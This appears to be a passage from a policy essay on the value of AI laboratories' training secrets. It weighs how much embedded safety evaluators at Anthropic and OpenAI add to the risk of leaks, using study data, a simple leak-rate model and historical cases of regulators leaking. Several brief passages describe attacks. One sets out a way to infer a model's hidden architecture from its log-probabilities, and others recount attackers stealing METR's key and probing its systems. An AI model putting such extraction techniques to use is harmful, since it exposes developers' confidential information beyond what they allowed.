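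Small models show the opposite pattern. The compute that a major developer needed to score 15% fell about fifty-fold, from 10^23.1 calculations for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developer effects each account for about half of that reduction. Mertens and colleagues conclude that private know-how mostly helps companies make small models with less compute, and that no company is likely to stay ahead at the frontier without more compute than its rivals.

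### Whether the developer effect measures secrets

The 61-fold figure does not measure the value of a frontier laboratory's secrets, because it is a comparison with small developers, whereas a leading laboratory worries about other leading laboratories. Nvidia and Microsoft rank highest. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimated advantage is equivalent to roughly 9 to 13 times the compute, and none of the three estimates is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. OpenAI's estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about five times *less* efficient than a small developer to more than 500 times more efficient.

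One reason is that these companies don't publish how much compute they use. Mertens and colleagues took estimates from a third-party website, lifearchitect.ai, and acknowledge that the figures are very uncertain. If the website's figure for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, scale contributed about 0.8 less than the study's estimate, and GPT-4.5 looks wasteful only because the compute figure is wrong.

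The researchers repeated the analysis without the website's figures and report that scale remained the main driver at the frontier. In this version, the best model is DeepSeek V3, and scale adds 1.5 to the log-odds. But they put V3's training at 10^25.8 calculations, about sixteen times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which includes V3 as its base. They probably counted all of V3's weights, although V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only a small fraction of them for each piece of text. With Epoch's figure and the same slope, scale would add only about 0.55, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. This check therefore doesn't support the claim that scale dominates, though the claim may well be true. The estimate of DeepSeek's developer effect, equivalent to 2.3 times the compute, is probably too low for the same reason.

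The developer effect also includes much more than secrets. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning, good datasets, teacher models and "engineering excellence" among its possible sources. The compute formula covers only the model's own training, so a company that trains a small model on a big model's answers benefits from the big model's compute without having it counted. Epoch AI estimates that when DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models, the compute savings ranged from severalfold on a science test to a hundredfold or more on a maths test. Teacher models could therefore account for most of a 60-fold advantage. The advantage would still be real, but a rival would need a teacher model as well as the recipe to get it.

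The main results also rest on one benchmark, though a second analysis of competition maths problems gave a similar picture, with a somewhat larger role for developer effects. The data stop in March 2025. The researchers left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute such models use while reasoning, so the main results don't cover the best-documented secret of the period. When they added those models back, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

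The equation gives each developer a single average effect for the whole two and a half years, so a company with a huge advantage for six months and none afterwards would get a moderate effect throughout. A developer effect therefore doesn't prove that know-how lasts for years.

### Why one company's models differ so much

The 41-fold spread among models remains after the researchers remove the effects of compute, release period and developer. So the same company, in the same period, produces some models that use compute dozens of times more efficiently than others.

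If a company's advantage were a fixed list of tricks, its staff could apply the list to every model and get fairly similar results. The spread in results among its models suggests that much of what makes a particular model good is specific to that model, or that even experienced teams can't reliably predict how training will turn out. Either way, a rival who stole the list or learned it through an overseer would get less than expected.

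Other factors could explain some of the spread. A company may tune one model for coding and another for general knowledge, and only the second will score well on MMLU-Pro. Only some models are trained with the help of a teacher model. Errors in the compute figures can also look like differences in efficiency. A company may discover something halfway through a period that makes its later models better than its earlier ones, and other companies could use that discovery too if they learned it. On the maths benchmark the spread is 186-fold, which Mertens and colleagues think may reflect some developers aiming specifically at maths. So the spread is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a simple recipe.

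### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Some methods save more compute the bigger the model gets. Epoch AI gives the transformer as an example. This could protect a leader. Suppose a method saves nothing at a certain small scale, but the share of the usual compute it needs halves with every tenfold increase in scale. A university group testing it at the small scale would see no improvement and drop it. A laboratory doing a training run a thousand times larger would need only an eighth of the compute it would otherwise have used.

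Finding such methods is also expensive, because it takes large experiments to learn which ideas keep working as models grow. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why scaling laws and reasoning models came from rich organisations. But it also suggests that a rich laboratory may stick to what it knows, because a failed experiment costs more when training runs are enormous, while a company short of compute has good reason to gamble on methods that could save a lot of it.

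An advantage that depends on having many chips can last for years without any secrecy. Google published the transformer in 2017, and the companies with the most chips still got the most out of it. A leading developer loses little by telling a small one about a large-scale method, because the small developer can't use it. It could lose a lot by telling an equally rich rival, although that rival is also the most able to find the method for itself.

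Mertens and colleagues checked whether the benefit of extra compute had grown over time, as it should have if the field had adopted many such methods. The estimated benefit of a tenfold increase in compute rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the rise was well within the margin of error. They had too few models to run a similar test on individual companies, so nobody has measured how much of any laboratory's lead comes from private large-scale methods.

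### Companies that tried to catch up

If know-how mostly travels with people, a company with enough money should be able to buy it by hiring them. Meta tried this on a large scale in 2025, when it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered enormous pay to researchers from competitors. In April 2026 Epoch AI's author still thought the outcome was open. Even a clear success would be hard to interpret, because Meta can also buy chips, and nobody could say whether the people or the chips had closed the gap. Meta also had know-how of its own before the hiring spree. If the MIT estimates are roughly right, OpenAI's advantage in methods at that point was worth about a doubling of compute, which Meta could have paid for.

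xAI is a better test of compute without the matching know-how. Epoch AI's author thinks that its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were probably inefficient for their size, and he uses them to illustrate why the most compute doesn't always produce the best model. He guesses the same about Doubao Pro, from ByteDance, the company whose researchers had sorted out GRPO so neatly. So a company can have first-rate people working on one part of a recipe and still waste compute on the whole. Mertens and colleagues, oddly, give xAI a higher estimate than OpenAI or Anthropic. The two sources can't easily both be right about xAI, and neither has its actual figures.

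DeepSeek is the best example of a company that nearly caught up with the leading AI companies on much less money. Buck notes that its V3 model was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. DeepSeek had probably discovered some things for itself, though distillation may also have helped. It hasn't kept up with the frontier since.

Catching up once doesn't seem to be enough for companies in this position. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, even though he has a strong incentive to say the opposite. But he didn't say whether the cause was methods or chips, and Epoch mostly blames chips.

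### The view that there aren't many secrets

Buck doubts that AI companies have many important secrets. Open-weight models aren't far behind, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He thinks relatively little was ever widely known across the frontier companies but not public. OpenAI's early work on reasoning was an important secret, but he suspects there are fewer like it now. His interest is in safety, so he could be right about what matters to him and still be missing tricks that a competitor would pay for.

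The usual reply, which he and Anders accept, is that distillation hides how far behind the followers' own methods are. As a rough estimate of how much it might hide, suppose distillation makes up for a fivefold disadvantage in compute, which would fit Epoch AI's guess. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, the long-run estimate that RAND cites, a fivefold improvement takes about 19 months. A follower whose model is a few months behind the leader's could therefore be a year and a half further behind in the methods it could use without distillation.

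That calculation relies heavily on guesses. Progress doesn't come at a steady rate. In the MIT data, all the shared progress came between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. It's also hard to tell who has distilled from whom. One technique looks for words that a model uses unusually often and traces them to other models. It suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. But Epoch's author isn't sure how much weight to give it, and he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

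## How much an overseer's access adds to the risk of a leak

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that outside evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Both companies had promised these evaluators editorial independence the month before, but two people familiar with the talks said that as of 5 October both were still seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish. One of the two also said that measures under discussion to prevent leaks would have laboratory staff watch the evaluators at work and bar anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

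Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Neither reply, as Reuters reported it, addressed the fear about rivals.

An evaluator could leak a laboratory's secrets in a published report, which every competitor could read at once, though the laboratory can review it first. An evaluator could also leak them in a careless conversation or after moving to a new job. That might inform only one competitor, but the laboratory couldn't check beforehand what was disclosed.

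### What evaluators may see

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters, it is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but evaluators may challenge them in public. Evaluators in the third tier also get access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, and METR is in the third.

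METR's staff at Anthropic can't see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives a slightly different account, in which Anthropic can have "certain model architecture details" cut from what METR publishes. The difference matters because evaluators could still leak details they had seen but had to leave out of a report.

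Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. So at least one leading laboratory already treats sharing information with an overseer, even information about training, as much safer than making it public.

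OpenAI has moved more cautiously. It ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research in the summer, and on 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods" among its protocols. In the table, the terms for the pilot come from CNA; those for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026); and those for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

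| Arrangement | People and time | What limits their exposure to secrets |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Escorts on site; OpenAI devices that never left the premises |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced October 2026 | No customer data, privileged material or (in Reuters' account) architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can withhold material to protect its intellectual property, and chooses which staff they talk to |
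| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI vets the staff; a handful of models and selected evaluations |

METR appears in this table at both companies, and it is due to carry out two more assessments at OpenAI. A ban on working at two laboratories at once would therefore have to apply to individual evaluators rather than whole organisations, or METR would have to choose between the two companies.

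Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

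Evaluators with broad access seem to see things that competitors would want. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

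That counts against the second premise of the argument against secrecy, that overseers mostly learn things that would spread quickly anyway. If Anthropic is right about the redacted material, several people at METR now know things that would help a competitor. But Anthropic is judging its own secrets and has reason to overestimate their value. The study was also about the pace of research, so the redacted passages may have had little to do with training methods.

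### What a rival would have learned anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse AI or to help others prevent the misuse. One factor they consider is *counterfactual possession*, which is whether somebody would have got the knowledge without the publication, perhaps by discovering it independently. If so, publishing it changes little. Another factor is whether that person can absorb and apply the knowledge.

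Their paper is about publication, which reaches everyone. A secret told to an overseer does commercial harm only if the overseer leaks it, a rival can use it, and the rival wasn't about to get it some other way.

Competitors who learn a method without a leak nearly always learn it later, as happened with DeepSeek's reasoning model. A leak therefore loses the laboratory whatever time was left in its lead, and simple arithmetic shows how much of that time an overseer puts at risk.

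### A simple model of the added risk

The following model is an illustration, because nobody has measured the rates in it. Suppose a secret escapes at a monthly rate *a* by all the other routes, including independent discovery, and at a further monthly rate *b* through an overseer. If both rates are constant, the secret's expected life is 1/*a* without the overseer and 1/(*a* + *b*) with one. The overseer therefore shortens its life by

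1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) = *b* / (*a*(*a* + *b*)).

When the chance of a leak through the overseer is small, this is roughly *bT*², where *T* = 1/*a* is the secret's natural life.

A 1% chance per year that the overseer leaks the secret corresponds to a *b* of about 0.00084 per month. At that rate, a secret with a natural life of 6 months loses about one day. A secret with a natural life of 60 months, ten times as long, loses about 2.9 months, which is almost a hundred times as much.

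An overseer's access does more harm to a long-lived secret for two reasons. The overseer has more time to leak it, so the chance that they are the one who leaks it rises from 0.5% to 4.8%. A leak by the overseer would also destroy an expected 60 months of secrecy instead of 6. Both *q* and *L* in the earlier calculation are therefore higher, and the expected loss is their product.

The table gives the expected loss for other values.

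| Natural life of the secret | 1% yearly chance of a leak through the overseer | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 day | 5 days | 9 days |
| 12 months | 4 days | 18 days | 1.1 months |
| 24 months | 14 days | 2.2 months | 4.2 months |
| 60 months | 2.9 months | 12 months | 21 months |

This means the first and third premises of the argument against secrecy aren't really separate. If methods reach rivals within six months, even a fairly careless overseer shortens the laboratory's lead by only days. If the methods would otherwise stay secret for five years, the laboratory needs a very careful overseer and can reasonably ask for evidence that the overseer is careful.

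### Where the model goes wrong

With a constant *a*, the model gives a secret that has already lasted four years the same expected remaining life as a new one. That is unlikely, because the field moves on and old methods stop being worth stealing. At the other extreme, suppose a secret would become public after exactly 60 months without an overseer. An overseer with a 1% yearly chance of leaking it would shorten its expected life by about 1.5 months. This is half the model's figure, because a leak would come, on average, about halfway through the 60 months.

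The risk through the overseer also depends on how long the overseer holds the secret. If an evaluator has access to files for six weeks and keeps nothing afterward, the chance of a leak at a rate of 1% a year is about 0.12%. For the 60-month secret, this comes to an expected loss of two days. The 2.9 months in the table assume the same leak rate, but for an evaluator who remembers the secret for as long as it is worth anything.

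A more serious problem is that the model treats *a* and *b* as independent. Suppose secrets leak only through people, and six evaluators learn a secret that 600 employees already know. If each evaluator is exactly as likely to leak it as each employee, *b* is 1% of *a*. The evaluators' access then shortens the secret's life by about 1%, or two days out of 6 months and 18 days out of 60 months. The loss grows in proportion to the secret's life rather than with its square, as it does in the model.

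But far fewer people may know the most valuable secrets. If only 20 employees know one, giving six evaluators access raises the leak rate by 30%, and a secret that would have lasted 60 months lasts almost 14 months less. Showing it to only one evaluator would greatly reduce that loss.

It isn't clear whether an evaluator is more likely to leak than an employee. An evaluator doesn't train competing models, and an organisation like METR would probably lose access to every laboratory if it leaked the secrets of one. But evaluators may work with several laboratories in the same year. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, which makes them more independent but removes one of an employee's reasons to keep quiet.

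An overseer could also make other leaks less likely, for instance by finding a hole in the laboratory's security. To cancel out a 1% yearly risk, they would need to reduce the rate of other leaks by 5% for a 60-month secret, but by only 0.5% for a 6-month one. That might be achievable where the main danger is theft, but not where rivals can infer the method from the product.

Finally, the model treats a leak to one rival as a leak to all of them. If an evaluator leaks a method to one of four close competitors, the laboratory keeps its lead over the other three, so the model overstates the loss. It overstates the loss by less if that competitor publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did with R1, because the other three may then learn the leaked method too.

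### Which parts of a recipe carry most of the cost

The parts of a training recipe stay secret for very different lengths of time, and some are far easier to carry away than others. The cases in the earlier sections suggest a rough way to sort them, though the lengths of time are estimates.

| Part of the recipe | Can someone carry it out in a sentence? | How long it would stay secret | Cost of showing it to an overseer |
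|---|---|---|---|
| The idea behind a released product | Yes | Months | Low |
| Detailed settings for a known method | No, but a page would do | Months | Low |
| The idea behind an unreleased model | Yes | Until release and a few months after | High if release is far off |
| Scaling findings and failed experiments | Yes | Possibly years | High |
| Data mixtures | Only in outline | Possibly years | Depends on who holds the files |
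| Training code and infrastructure | No | Possibly years | Low if the files stay on site |

A laboratory can do a lot to keep files from leaking, such as issuing its own devices, forbidding copying, logging who opens what, and closing accounts automatically when the work ends. Charnock and colleagues list most of these measures and note that other industries use them routinely. None of them stops an evaluator from passing on a sentence they remember, so *b* is probably higher for compact insights than for code.

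In an invented recipe with ten items, one item accounts for 78% of the expected loss from leaks through the overseer. Seven of the items are compact ideas that would last 6 months, each with a 1% yearly chance of leaking this way. Together they lose an expected 0.2 months. Two are bulky items, such as training code, that would last 60 months, but site controls cut their risk to 0.1% a year. Together they lose 0.6 months. The last is a compact insight that would also last 60 months but has a 1% yearly risk, and it loses 2.9 months.

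The result depends on the controls. If the code were as likely to leak as the compact insight, each of the two bulky items would add as much to the expected loss of secrecy as the insight does. Adding up the months also assumes that a month of secrecy is worth the same for every item, which can't be quite right. Still, on any plausible numbers, the loss is concentrated in insights that are short enough to remember and haven't yet spread, and most of a recipe doesn't consist of such insights.

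The same idea can also move from one row to another over time. At a 1% yearly risk of a leak, the expected loss from showing an overseer the idea behind o1 would have been about twelve times as large when it had fourteen months left as a secret as on the day of release, when it had four. Embedded evaluators will tend to see ideas early, when the expected loss is larger.

Anthropic's exclusion of architecture makes some sense under this sorting, because an architectural change can be easy to describe and hard to see from outside. If Buck is right that the publicly known changes don't matter for understanding alignment, METR loses little by not hearing about the private ones.

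The exclusion may be less secure than it looks, though. An evaluator who gets a model's log-probabilities, which represent the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, can use them to work out some of its internal dimensions. Charnock and colleagues give this as an example of how access to a model can reveal undisclosed architecture. The evaluator would have to do this deliberately, and a laboratory that logs every query has a fair chance of noticing.

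### What evaluators pick up by staying for months

Reading documents doesn't transfer tacit skill, but the new evaluators do more than read, and they stay much longer than earlier evaluators did. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. A year later, Apollo was sending six people into OpenAI for four months.

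For comparison, the Glasgow physicists learned to measure sapphire after about three weeks with people who already could. So four months is long enough to pass on a skill, if the people involved do the right things together.

Overseers mostly don't work with developers the way the physicists worked with each other, side by side on the same measurement until it came out right. Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, read transcripts and run some tests of their own. Someone could do this well for six weeks and be no better at rescuing a training run that has started to go wrong. A rival who hired that person would also be learning from a "middle man", and nobody in Collins's study of lasers succeeded that way.

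Goodfire's arrangement is closer to the kind of work that transmits skill. Goodfire will embed researchers at OpenAI to monitor training runs, fix undesired behaviour and improve alignment. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. People who spend months helping to debug a laboratory's training will probably develop a sense of which problems matter, but they would still have to work closely with a rival to pass it on.

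Knowledge of what failed is different, because passing it on takes no skill. An employee might tell an evaluator over lunch, "We tried that for three months and it didn't help." OpenAI's rules make such conversations less likely. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, though they can ask to speak to others. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation gets substantive.

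Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the radio station that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, its staff messaging system. She objects to that and to the limits on interviews, because employees "tell you what you're missing." She is surely right, but those messages and conversations would also be the easiest way for an evaluator to learn about failed experiments. The rules that best protect OpenAI's secrets are therefore among those that most limit what evaluators find out.

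A cool-off period, which makes an evaluator wait before working for a competitor, helps most with secrets that were low-risk to show in the first place. Suppose the wait is six months. In the simple model, a secret with a natural life of 6 months has a 63% chance of leaking by other routes before the wait ends, so the evaluator often has nothing left to reveal. For a secret with a natural life of 60 months, the chance is only 10%. The wait may still help with longer-lived secrets, since people forget details.

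Evaluators also have their own confidentiality rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. METR says the policy is mainly meant to stop leaks in conversation and through its computer systems, although limiting who knows what also reduces the risk from a dishonest insider. If METR applies the policy strictly, which outsiders can't easily check, its staff working at Anthropic won't tell their colleagues working at OpenAI what they have seen.

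### How often overseers have lost secrets

Other industries have let regulators and auditors see trade secrets for decades, and some of those secrets have leaked. The best-known recent case is a cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency, which approves medicines for the EU. The agency disclosed the attack in December 2020, and Pfizer and BioNTech said the attackers had reached documents from their Covid-19 vaccine application on one of the agency's servers. Some of the stolen material appeared online in January 2021, and the agency said the attackers had altered some of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

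This was among the worst failures a regulator can have, because it involved one of the most valuable products in the world. The visible harm was mostly to public confidence. No rival is known to have used the leak to make a vaccine, which would also have required factories and people who knew how to make such vaccines.

Some leaks from financial regulators have made people money. In 2016 hackers broke into the system that companies use to file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission later alleged that traders used unpublished results from it to make at least $4.1 million. The results would have stayed secret for only hours or days anyway, because the companies were about to publish them. The simple model would therefore count almost no loss of secrecy, which shows why harm shouldn't be measured only in time.

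Overseers' current and former staff have also leaked secrets. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits its regulator planned to inspect. It got them from people it had hired from the regulator and a contact who still worked there. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating in training exams. The case resembles what AI laboratories fear, because the information was short and people took it with them when they changed jobs.

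These cases show that overseers do lose secrets, but not how often. To know that, we would need to know how many secrets the same bodies kept, which must be an enormous number, and how many leaks nobody noticed.

The medicines case also shows that the risk depends on where the files are kept, since the attackers could take the documents from the agency because the companies had sent them there. METR's staff use Anthropic's hardware at Anthropic, and in OpenAI's summer pilot the devices stayed in the building. A break-in at METR's own offices should therefore expose much less, though METR will have notes and draft reports there, and its staff will remember what they saw.

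Attackers have already targeted METR, which describes two incidents in a post on its own security (METR, 2026). In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. It calls both incidents near-misses and has since spent more on security.

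No AI evaluator or regulator is publicly known to have leaked a laboratory's training secrets. The closest case is the April 2026 theft from Mercor, which is a supplier rather than an overseer.

A record without leaks is still weak evidence that the risk is low, because the record is so short. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts, lists its first review of an Anthropic risk report under October 2025 and its three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring under March 2026. Even ten years of such access at one laboratory without a leak would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk as high as 26%. We would need about 300 laboratory-years without a leak to show that the risk was below 1%.

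Charnock and colleagues' claim that leaks are unlikely is a judgement about safeguards, not a measured rate. For a secret that would last six months, it hardly matters whether the true risk is 1% or 10% a year, since the expected loss is one day or nine. For a secret that would last five years, the expected loss is three months at 1% and nearly two years at 10%.

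## What a lead of a few months is worth

If an overseer's access costs a laboratory a few days or months of its lead, somebody has to decide whether that is a lot. The fourth premise of the argument against secrecy is that the lead at stake is worth less than what oversight gains. A lead can be good for at least three things:

- *Commercial advantage*: the laboratory can sell a better or cheaper model than its competitors.
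- *Denial*: a hostile state has to do without the method, and so does a covert project, meaning one that trains models in secret and in breach of a law or treaty.
- *Room to slow down*: the leader can spend time on safety without a less careful rival overtaking it.

A leak can harm a laboratory's commercial advantage, its room to slow down, or the denial of its methods to foreign rivals, depending on who learns the secret. If an evaluator takes a method to a competing American laboratory, the first laboratory loses some commercial advantage and, if the competitor was close behind, some room to slow down. Denial suffers only indirectly, because more people now know the method. If a foreign intelligence service steals an evaluator's notes, denial suffers directly, but the laboratory may lose few customers. A careless sentence in a published report could damage all three.

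Most of the commercial advantage of a lead goes to the laboratory's shareholders, and a competitor's customers may benefit when the competitor learns the method. A lead can also keep the method from adversaries and give the laboratory room to slow down, which matter to everyone else too. A regulator weighing a laboratory's objection to disclosure therefore has reason to discount lost sales, but not the loss of these other two benefits.

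A lead gives a developer time to slow down, but this helps only if the developer uses it. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from March 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. This was just before ChatGPT came out, and he thinks the delay had significant commercial consequences. So a few months can be long enough to be useful, but in this case the race started anyway and Anthropic gave up its chance to be first.

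Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, suggest another use for the time between finishing a model and releasing it. A laboratory could let security firms find and fix software flaws with the model before attackers have anything as good. This works only while no competitor has released a similar model.

### How far apart four months puts two models

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, almost twice as fast as in the two years before. At that rate, a four-month lead is about 4.8 points. OpenAI's scores rose by roughly that much, from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 154.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December (in Epoch AI's May 2026 data). The error ranges of those two scores mostly overlap, so the two models are barely distinguishable on the benchmarks.

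Epoch AI measured a larger gap between the best open-weight models and the leading models, averaging 8 points from January to May 2026. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months later. At the usual rate of progress, models take six or seven months to gain 8 points. This fits the six-month lag on the stricter of Epoch's two tests, while the four-month lag comes from the looser one.

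An eight-point difference is roughly as large as the gap CAISI found between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, which was more than tenfold in odds.

Leads over the nearest competitor are much shorter. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Progress over seven weeks amounts to about 2 points on the index.

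Commercial advantage and room to slow down depend on a laboratory's overall lead over its nearest competitor, which is often only weeks, so a leak often can't destroy more than that. A single method can stay secret for longer, and a laboratory may be further ahead with models it hasn't released. When the aim is to deny methods to China, the lead is longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by as much as 14. Seven months corresponds to 8 or 9 points, so a leak to China could destroy a larger lead than a leak to another laboratory in San Francisco.

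Sharing a method with an overseer puts only a small part of this lead at risk. With a 1% yearly chance of a leak, the expected loss on a six-month secret was about one day of lead, or 0.04 index points. With a 10% chance, it was nine days, or less than 0.4 points. Both estimates are too high for most secrets, because they assume that a laboratory would lose its entire lead if one method leaked.

### Why some people think months matter

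In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for guarding a lead. He argued in *Situational Awareness* that America's algorithmic secrets could soon be worth as much to China as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. For comparison, he guessed that American limits on chip exports had roughly tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories.

His figure applies to a lead of years. He estimated that better algorithms improve efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 10^0.5, or 3.2. Over four months this comes to

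10^(0.5 × 4/12) ≈ 1.5.

A four-month lead in methods is therefore worth about one and a half times the computing power, and a tenfold advantage requires a two-year lead. Other estimates are similar. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, as in the estimate RAND cites, four months is worth a factor of 1.4. Amodei said in an interview that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, which gives a factor of 1.6. Aschenbrenner could reach much larger numbers because he expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default if they kept their secrets.

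He similarly thought that a lead of one or two years would give a reasonable margin to get safety right, whereas a lead of one or two months would leave "no room at all". Critics of secrecy could use this to argue that the typical seven-week lead over the nearest competitor is nearly useless for safety, so a leak that destroyed it would do the public little harm. America's seven-month lead over China is harder to judge because it falls between his two ranges. He imagined a leader spending an extra six months on safety research at a critical moment, which would use up almost the whole lead.

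Aschenbrenner also predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that without such leaks the leaders would pull far ahead of everyone else. They haven't pulled far ahead. That could be because secrets leaked, and some probably did. But the most important known breakthrough of that period was the reasoning model, and DeepSeek had the algorithm for its version before OpenAI released o1. It could have developed that algorithm without stolen secrets, even if it also learned from American models' outputs.

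Aschenbrenner takes a better example from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and, under pressure from a colleague, kept the result secret. A German physicist then made the same measurement and got it wrong. With no published figure to check against, the German project turned to heavy water instead of graphite, which Aschenbrenner says doomed it. "Doomed" may be too strong, since the project had plenty of other problems. Still, if the account is roughly right, withholding one number hurt the German project more than anyone could have guessed from how long the number took to measure. A secret that keeps a competitor on the wrong path can be worth much more than its share of an average lead.

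Amodei told CFR, while asking for government help against industrial espionage, that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code." He gave no examples, and he has a reason to pick a big number because he heads a company that wants protection, but the figure isn't absurd. By his estimate of how fast training costs fall, a run that costs $1 billion with today's methods would cost about $1.6 billion with methods four months older. A single method could well account for $100 million of the difference.

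If he is right, an evaluator with a 1% yearly chance of leaking one of these secrets costs the laboratory about $1 million a year on average. Showing the evaluator the secret is worth that if it cuts the yearly chance of, say, a $10 billion accident by at least 0.01 percentage points. For fifty such secrets, the cut would have to be 0.5 percentage points, which is no longer trivially easy to achieve. A careful laboratory would then want to know which of the fifty the evaluator needs. The real cost is probably lower, though, because competitors will soon find many of those secrets on their own.

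Delaney and Acharya worry more about finished models that a laboratory hasn't released. They call this hidden frontier America's greatest technological advantage, and argue that a country trying to overtake the leader, rather than just follow closely, would have to steal such models while they are new. Their argument is mostly about weights. Someone who stole a recipe would still have to pay for the training. People can think a lead is enormously valuable without wanting to keep overseers in the dark. Delaney and Acharya want laboratories to guard their internal models better and also to tell the government more about them, with official testing earlier in development.

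### When AI systems do the research

All these estimates assume that a month of research will produce roughly as much as it does now. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a month could produce a lot more, as Buck points out.

If research ran at five times its current pace, a four-month lead would be worth about 24 points on Epoch's index, the gap between the first version of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Those two models came out nearly two and a half years apart.

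The lead would stay at four months only if followers didn't speed up as well. If every laboratory had equally good AI systems doing research, followers would catch up sooner, and the gap in ability might hardly change. The gap would grow if the leader kept its best research system to itself. Delaney and Acharya think companies will have a strong incentive to do so, since selling the system would give competitors the same help.

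Automation could also close several routes by which methods now spread. A laboratory that did most of its experiments with AI agents would need fewer people to know each method, so fewer could take it to a competitor or talk about it, though somebody could still steal the records of the agents' work. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that only dozens of people at a laboratory needed the details of any given breakthrough, though thousands had access to the most important secrets. Buck expects that laboratories might delay releases and gossip might mostly stop, which would leave competitors with no product to study and few rumours to follow.

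This would weaken the first premise of the argument against secrecy. Secrets would last longer, each month of secrecy would be worth more, and six evaluators would make up a larger share of the people who knew a method. The expected loss from letting an overseer see it could become many times larger.

But the benefit would rise too, because outsiders would have almost no other way to learn what was happening. Buck warns that a two-month delay might then make much outside research irrelevant, and that the public might get a say only after companies had made irreversible decisions. He notes that a California law, SB 53, already requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally. If progress were five times faster, each report would cover what now takes fifteen months. Nobody knows whether the cost or the benefit would grow faster. But critics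 shouldn't base their argument on how quickly o1's method spread, because methods may spread least in the period when oversight may matter most.

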